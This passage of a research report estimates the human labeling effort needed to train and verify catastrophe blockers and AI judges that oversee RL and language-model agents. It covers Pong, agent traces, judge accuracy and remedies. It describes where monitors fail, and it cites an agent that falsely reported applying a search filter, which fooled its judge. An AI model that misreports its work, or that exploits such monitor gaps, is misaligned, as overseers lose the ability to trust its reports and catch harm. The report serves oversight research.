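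A careful agent can have a less reliable blocker, because the rate at which catastrophes get through is the attempt rate multiplied by the miss rate. To keep that rate below one per million steps, an agent that makes one attempt in 100,000 steps needs a blocker that misses fewer than one attempt in ten. The untrained Pong agent would need one that misses fewer than about one in 6,000. Showing that the blocker is reliable enough takes about 3 million observations in either case, or 667 hours at the Pong pace (calculated). But if the careful agent becomes less careful, as the agent did in Pong, those observations no longer show that the rate will stay below the limit.

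### More kinds of hazard and slower judgments

The rarest kind of catastrophe that the blocker has to recognize determines how long the labeling takes. Suppose a richer version of Pong had ten equally common kinds of catastrophe, and the blocker needed 120 examples of each. With Pong's other figures unchanged, the labeling would take 44 hours instead of 4.4. If one kind made up only 1% of all catastrophes, collecting 120 examples of it would take 443 hours, and the person would see about 12,000 catastrophes in that time.

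Space Invaders came close to this situation, because the agent rarely went near two of the three barriers. Road Runner is the best evidence on variety, because the agent can die in many ways. Its blocker was trained on about as many labels as Pong's, yet even the corrected version failed to prevent some deaths.

Other comparisons are weaker evidence about variety. Ant took about 1.7 times as many labels as Reacher in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, but the hazards in both followed simple geometric rules, so Ant's more complicated body may explain the difference. The gap between Point Goal and Point Circle mostly reflects how many steps each label covered. None of these experiments added kinds of hazard one at a time while keeping the rest of the task fixed, so any estimate of how fast *N* grows with variety is still a guess.

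There is more evidence on *t*. Labeling took 0.8 seconds for a Pong frame, about seven seconds for a recorded run of the candy-spilling robot, 7.9 seconds for a pair of driving clips in DROPJ, and at least 50 seconds for a reward sketch, which grades progress from moment to moment. The robot's camera images were much more detailed than a Pong screen, but a spill is easy to see. A detailed scene doesn't have to slow the labeler down much if the harm is visible and the question is simple.

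In many computer tasks, the harm isn't visible. An agent that deletes the wrong file or misreads a web page may leave nothing unusual on the screen, so the labeler has to work out what the agent was supposed to do.

### Reading the record of a long task

Agents built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, can search the web, write software and operate a computer over dozens or hundreds of steps. Researchers who study why these agents fail have people read and label the record of a run, called a trace. Most of the labels mark ordinary errors, so these studies show how much effort it takes to read traces but not how often dangerous actions occur.

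Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts examine 184 failures by teams of agents. For each one, the experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They divided up the failures, discussed doubtful cases and checked one another's work. Together they spent 84.3 hours, or 27.5 minutes per failure. *MAADBench* (2026), which compares the labeling effort for several such datasets, mistakenly gives 27.5 minutes as the time per annotator.

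When an agent failed to find information online, the experts had to look beyond the trace and visit the websites themselves to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Even so, each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four people with experience in software and debugging mark every error in 148 traces, rather than only the decisive one in each. Marking an average trace took 30 minutes for GAIA, a set of research questions, and 40 minutes for SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs. Four rounds of checking raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes per trace.

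Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, asked the simpler question of whether the agent completed its task. Three people independently judged each of 1,019 runs on computers and phones, some of them 100 steps long, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The whole process took roughly 800 hours.

The table compares these times with those in *Counsel* (2026), where people checked errors that AI models had flagged. Asterisks mark calculated figures.

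| Type of run | What people did | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions (GAIA) | Marked every error | 30 minutes, or 110 with checks |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench) | Marked every error | 40 minutes, or 120 with checks |
| Failures by teams of agents | Found the decisive error | 27.5 minutes, including checks* |
| Computer and phone use | Judged success or failure | 47 minutes for three readers and reviews* |
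| Conversations with users (τ-bench) | Checked AI-flagged errors | 20 minutes |
| Data-analysis code (DA-Code) | Checked AI-flagged errors | 30 minutes |

These figures probably understate how much work it takes to label the hardest traces. Zhang and colleagues left out most of one system's GAIA runs because its long logs were too complex to annotate. Deshpande and colleagues didn't have their annotators verify any information outside the trace.

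Labeling time grew more slowly than run length. The software repairs had about four times as many spans (recorded calls to a model or tool) as the research questions, yet took only a third longer to label. The labelers must have skimmed, since an average repair trace contained about 617,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading all of it would take 31 hours (calculated). Skimming is reasonable because much of a raw trace is formatting and repeated text, but a labeler who skims can miss a single dangerous command.

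Long traces can also make the labels less reliable. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science students looked for the root cause of failures in long traces. When two of them labeled the same trace, they picked the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. They agreed on which part of the system was responsible 66.1% of the time.

Knowing the task may help annotators agree. In *CodeTracer* (2026), each annotator handled every run of the same task and had the correct solution to refer to. Agreement on the critical step reached a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But extra checking doesn't remove every problem. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found inconsistent labels in the TRAIL data, including some where the annotator's written reason contradicted the marked text.

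### One training run, read by people

*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how many traces a training run can produce. In one experiment, a language-model agent learned household chores in a text-based simulator, and an AI model annotated every failed attempt. Failures fell from about 116 per training step (one update of the agent after a batch of attempts) at the start to 14 by the end.

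The prompts for the AI annotator were about 7,000 tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 21 minutes to read one. At 20 minutes per failure, the first training step would take 39 hours of reading and the last would take nearly five hours. If the number of failures fell steadily over 150 training steps, people would read 9,750 failed attempts in 3,250 hours, which is more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person (all calculated).

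Waiting for human labels would also be a problem. Training steps took about eight and a half minutes in two timed runs, so a laboratory would need about 275 people reading at once to keep up at the start of training (calculated).

In this experiment the labeling load shrank as the agent improved, whereas in Pong a better agent made labeling take more work. The load shrank here because the simulator reported which attempts had failed, so nobody had to search through the successful ones, and ρ in the formula was 1. A project can count on that only if something other than the labeler detects the harm. Otherwise somebody has to read the successful runs too, because an agent can complete its task and still cause damage.

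### Where the comparison with control tasks fails

If reviewers read at the speed measured for software repairs, about 74 seconds per span, and Pong's other figures stayed the same, the budget for 120 catastrophes would be 408 hours (calculated). Raising ρ to 100,000 would increase it to about 123 years of full-time work (calculated). These figures show how sensitive the budget is to reading time, but they are not forecasts, because several of the formula's assumptions don't hold for language-model agents.

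The Pong blocker started with no knowledge of the hazard, so it needed examples to learn even a simple rule. A language model has already learned from text what it means to delete a file or send money. The best AI judge that Sun and colleagues tested classified 89.7% of runs correctly using written instructions, without training on labeled examples from the benchmark. So *N* could be much smaller than 120 for hazards that people can describe in words. But the number of catastrophes needed for proof stays the same, because it depends only on the acceptable miss rate.

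In longer tasks, a mistake can also come well before the harm it causes. The Atari overseers could step in at the last moment. In a long computer task, the agent may misread something at step 12 and take a harmful action because of it at step 80. A person could still block that action, but only after understanding what came before. The person then needs more than a single span to judge the action, and *t* includes the time it takes to read the history.

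Web tasks also lack the reliable programs that stand in for the person in the robot simulators. Web tasks rely on hand-written rules instead, and *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found that these rules recognized only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name.

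The 3/*p* rule assumes that the test labels are right, so labeling errors also limit what a test can prove. When two experts judged the same set of web runs, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time. If people overlook one catastrophe in 20, they can't use their own labels to prove that a blocker misses fewer than one in 10,000, however many they collect.

Some differences make the labeler's job easier. Unlike a car in traffic, a computer agent can often wait while somebody reads. Software can also copy the state of a test machine and rerun a dangerous step safely, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

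### Can AI labelers take over the reading?

AI labelers are far cheaper than people. In the household experiment, one graphics processor handled 61 to 109 of the long prompts a minute, so it could annotate all 9,750 failures in about two hours (calculated). Sun and colleagues paid about $100 to judge their full set of runs once with Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate model they tested. The 800 hours of human work would cost $16,000 at $20 an hour (calculated).

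The models aren't accurate enough to replace people for rare hazards, though. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 11% of the failed runs, and 30% of those in a harder subset drawn mostly from runs on which the human annotators had disagreed. Across all 27 models that Sun and colleagues tested, wrongly accepting a failed run was about three times as common as wrongly rejecting a successful one.

The models made this mistake partly because they relied on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, about three times as many as any change to the screenshots. In a typical case that Lù and colleagues describe, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the run as a success. A judge could miss a dangerous action in the same way if the agent gave a false account of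 it.

Using several AI judges doesn't solve this, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the best three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best one alone. Yet for 99% of the runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict. People could therefore check the runs on which the judges disagree, although they would miss mistakes that all the judges share.

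Lù and colleagues also had judges look for side effects, which are closer to safety hazards than task failures are. In one version of the test, a judge based on GPT-4o mini found 71% of the runs with side effects, but only 7% of its warnings were correct. At that rate, a person who checked only the warnings would have to review about 14 to find one real side effect, and would miss the 29% of runs with side effects that the judge didn't flag. GPT-4o mini was small even for 2025, so newer models may do better, but the tests by Sun and colleagues covered task success, not side effects.

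People could save time by checking only the runs that an AI judge flags. As a rough calculation, suppose 100,000 runs include ten harmful ones, and the judge makes errors at the same rates as Claude Opus 4.8 did when judging task success. It would flag about 8,900 runs, including nine of the harmful ones. At 16 minutes per run, the most that one reader could have needed on average in the *OSReward* study, people would spend about 2,400 hours checking the flagged runs instead of 26,700 checking all of them, but they would miss one harmful run. To show that the judge misses fewer than 1% of harmful runs, they would need 300 harmful runs, 30 times as many as the batch contains.

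AI models can also help people label. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed search traces averaged 65,100 tokens, so a model first proposed passages where the error might lie, and a person then confirmed, moved or rejected each proposal. This is faster, but people may overlook errors outside the proposed passages. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a model drafted labels for coding traces and two people then reviewed each complete trace, which is slower but less likely to miss errors. The reviewers agreed closely, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, but both saw the same draft, which may have made their answers more similar.

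How much time such help saves is less clear. *Counsel*'s annotators spent 20 to 30 minutes on each trace, even though AI models had already flagged the errors. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes software in which a model labels a run in three to five seconds and a person can correct each label, but it doesn't measure how much human time this saves. Two models agreed on 91% of the labels, but with only 22 labels, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 99% (calculated).

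The largest reported saving comes from replacing people entirely. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an AI judge cut evaluation time from 86 hours to two and agreed with experts about 90% of the time. AI labeling can also have limits. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an AI annotator read every trace in full, and the study's budget ran out after 96 records. The annotator rated its confidence as high for only 38 of them.

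### Which remedies lower which costs?

Saunders and colleagues proposed several ways to reduce human time, and later experiments tested some of them. The table lists these methods along with AI labelers, and shows which term of the formula each one lowers.

| Remedy | Term lowered | Best evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking out hazards | ρ | New starting positions in Space Invaders cut an estimated 70 hours to 4 | Somebody has to cause or stage the hazard |
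| Judging imagined behavior | ρ | 54% of the queries in one DROPJ set included an unsafe clip | The simulator may leave hazards out |
| Selective queries | ρ, as seen by the person | SABRE asked about 0.2% of state-action pairs in a small artificial task | The selection itself can miss a hazard |
| Explanations | *N* | No direct test in the safety experiments | Each label takes longer |
| AI labelers checked by people | *t* | About 91% fewer hours in the calculation above | People never see what the AI misses |

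Seeking out hazards is the best-supported remedy, and it addresses the term that varied most in Pong. It is easy in a game, where researchers can move the agent to a different starting point. *AgentHorizon* (2026) gives an idea of the labor needed for computer tasks. Professional annotators designed pairs of nearly identical tasks and recorded themselves completing both. Each recording served as a success for one task and a realistic failure for the other. The 850 recordings took 3,400 hours, or four hours each.

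If reading a run takes 40 minutes, a person can read six in four hours. Staging a failure in four hours is therefore faster than reading runs until one turns up whenever fewer than one run in six contains a failure of the right kind. Even so, recording 30,000 staged failures would take 120,000 hours, or 60 years of full-time work (all calculated). Software could produce variations of each recording, but the variations would not be independent tests.

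Selective queries save the most when the agent spends long periods far from any danger. In Montezuma's Revenge, the overseer could take a break while the agent moved around familiar rooms and return when it was about to enter a new one. Saunders and colleagues point out that the software deciding when to call the person must not miss any new kind of catastrophe. The 3/*p* rule for the blocker also applies to proving that it doesn't. Blocking every unfamiliar action and letting a person review it later would mean nobody has to be on standby, but the agent would have to wait or do something else in the meantime.

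The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from easy conditions. SABRE's proof assumes a labeler who is never wrong, and its upper limit on labels grows with the square of the episode length, so doubling the length quadruples the limit if nothing else changes. In TraCeS's robot tasks, where hazards were common, choosing runs by uncertainty was only modestly better than choosing them at random. Random selection would do much worse if only one run in 100,000 contained a hazard.

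Explanations might help a blocker learn from fewer catastrophes. A labeler who blocks a move in Road Runner could add that the coyote is too close, which might keep the blocker from associating the danger with a particular part of the screen. Annotators of agent traces already write such reasons, and the 27.5 minutes per failure that Zhang and colleagues report include that work. Whether explanations save time depends on the ratio of *N* to *t*. If writing a reason doubles the time spent on each catastrophe but not on harmless frames, it adds 96 seconds to the 4.4-hour Pong session. If it also halves the number of catastrophes needed, it saves more than two hours (both figures are calculated).
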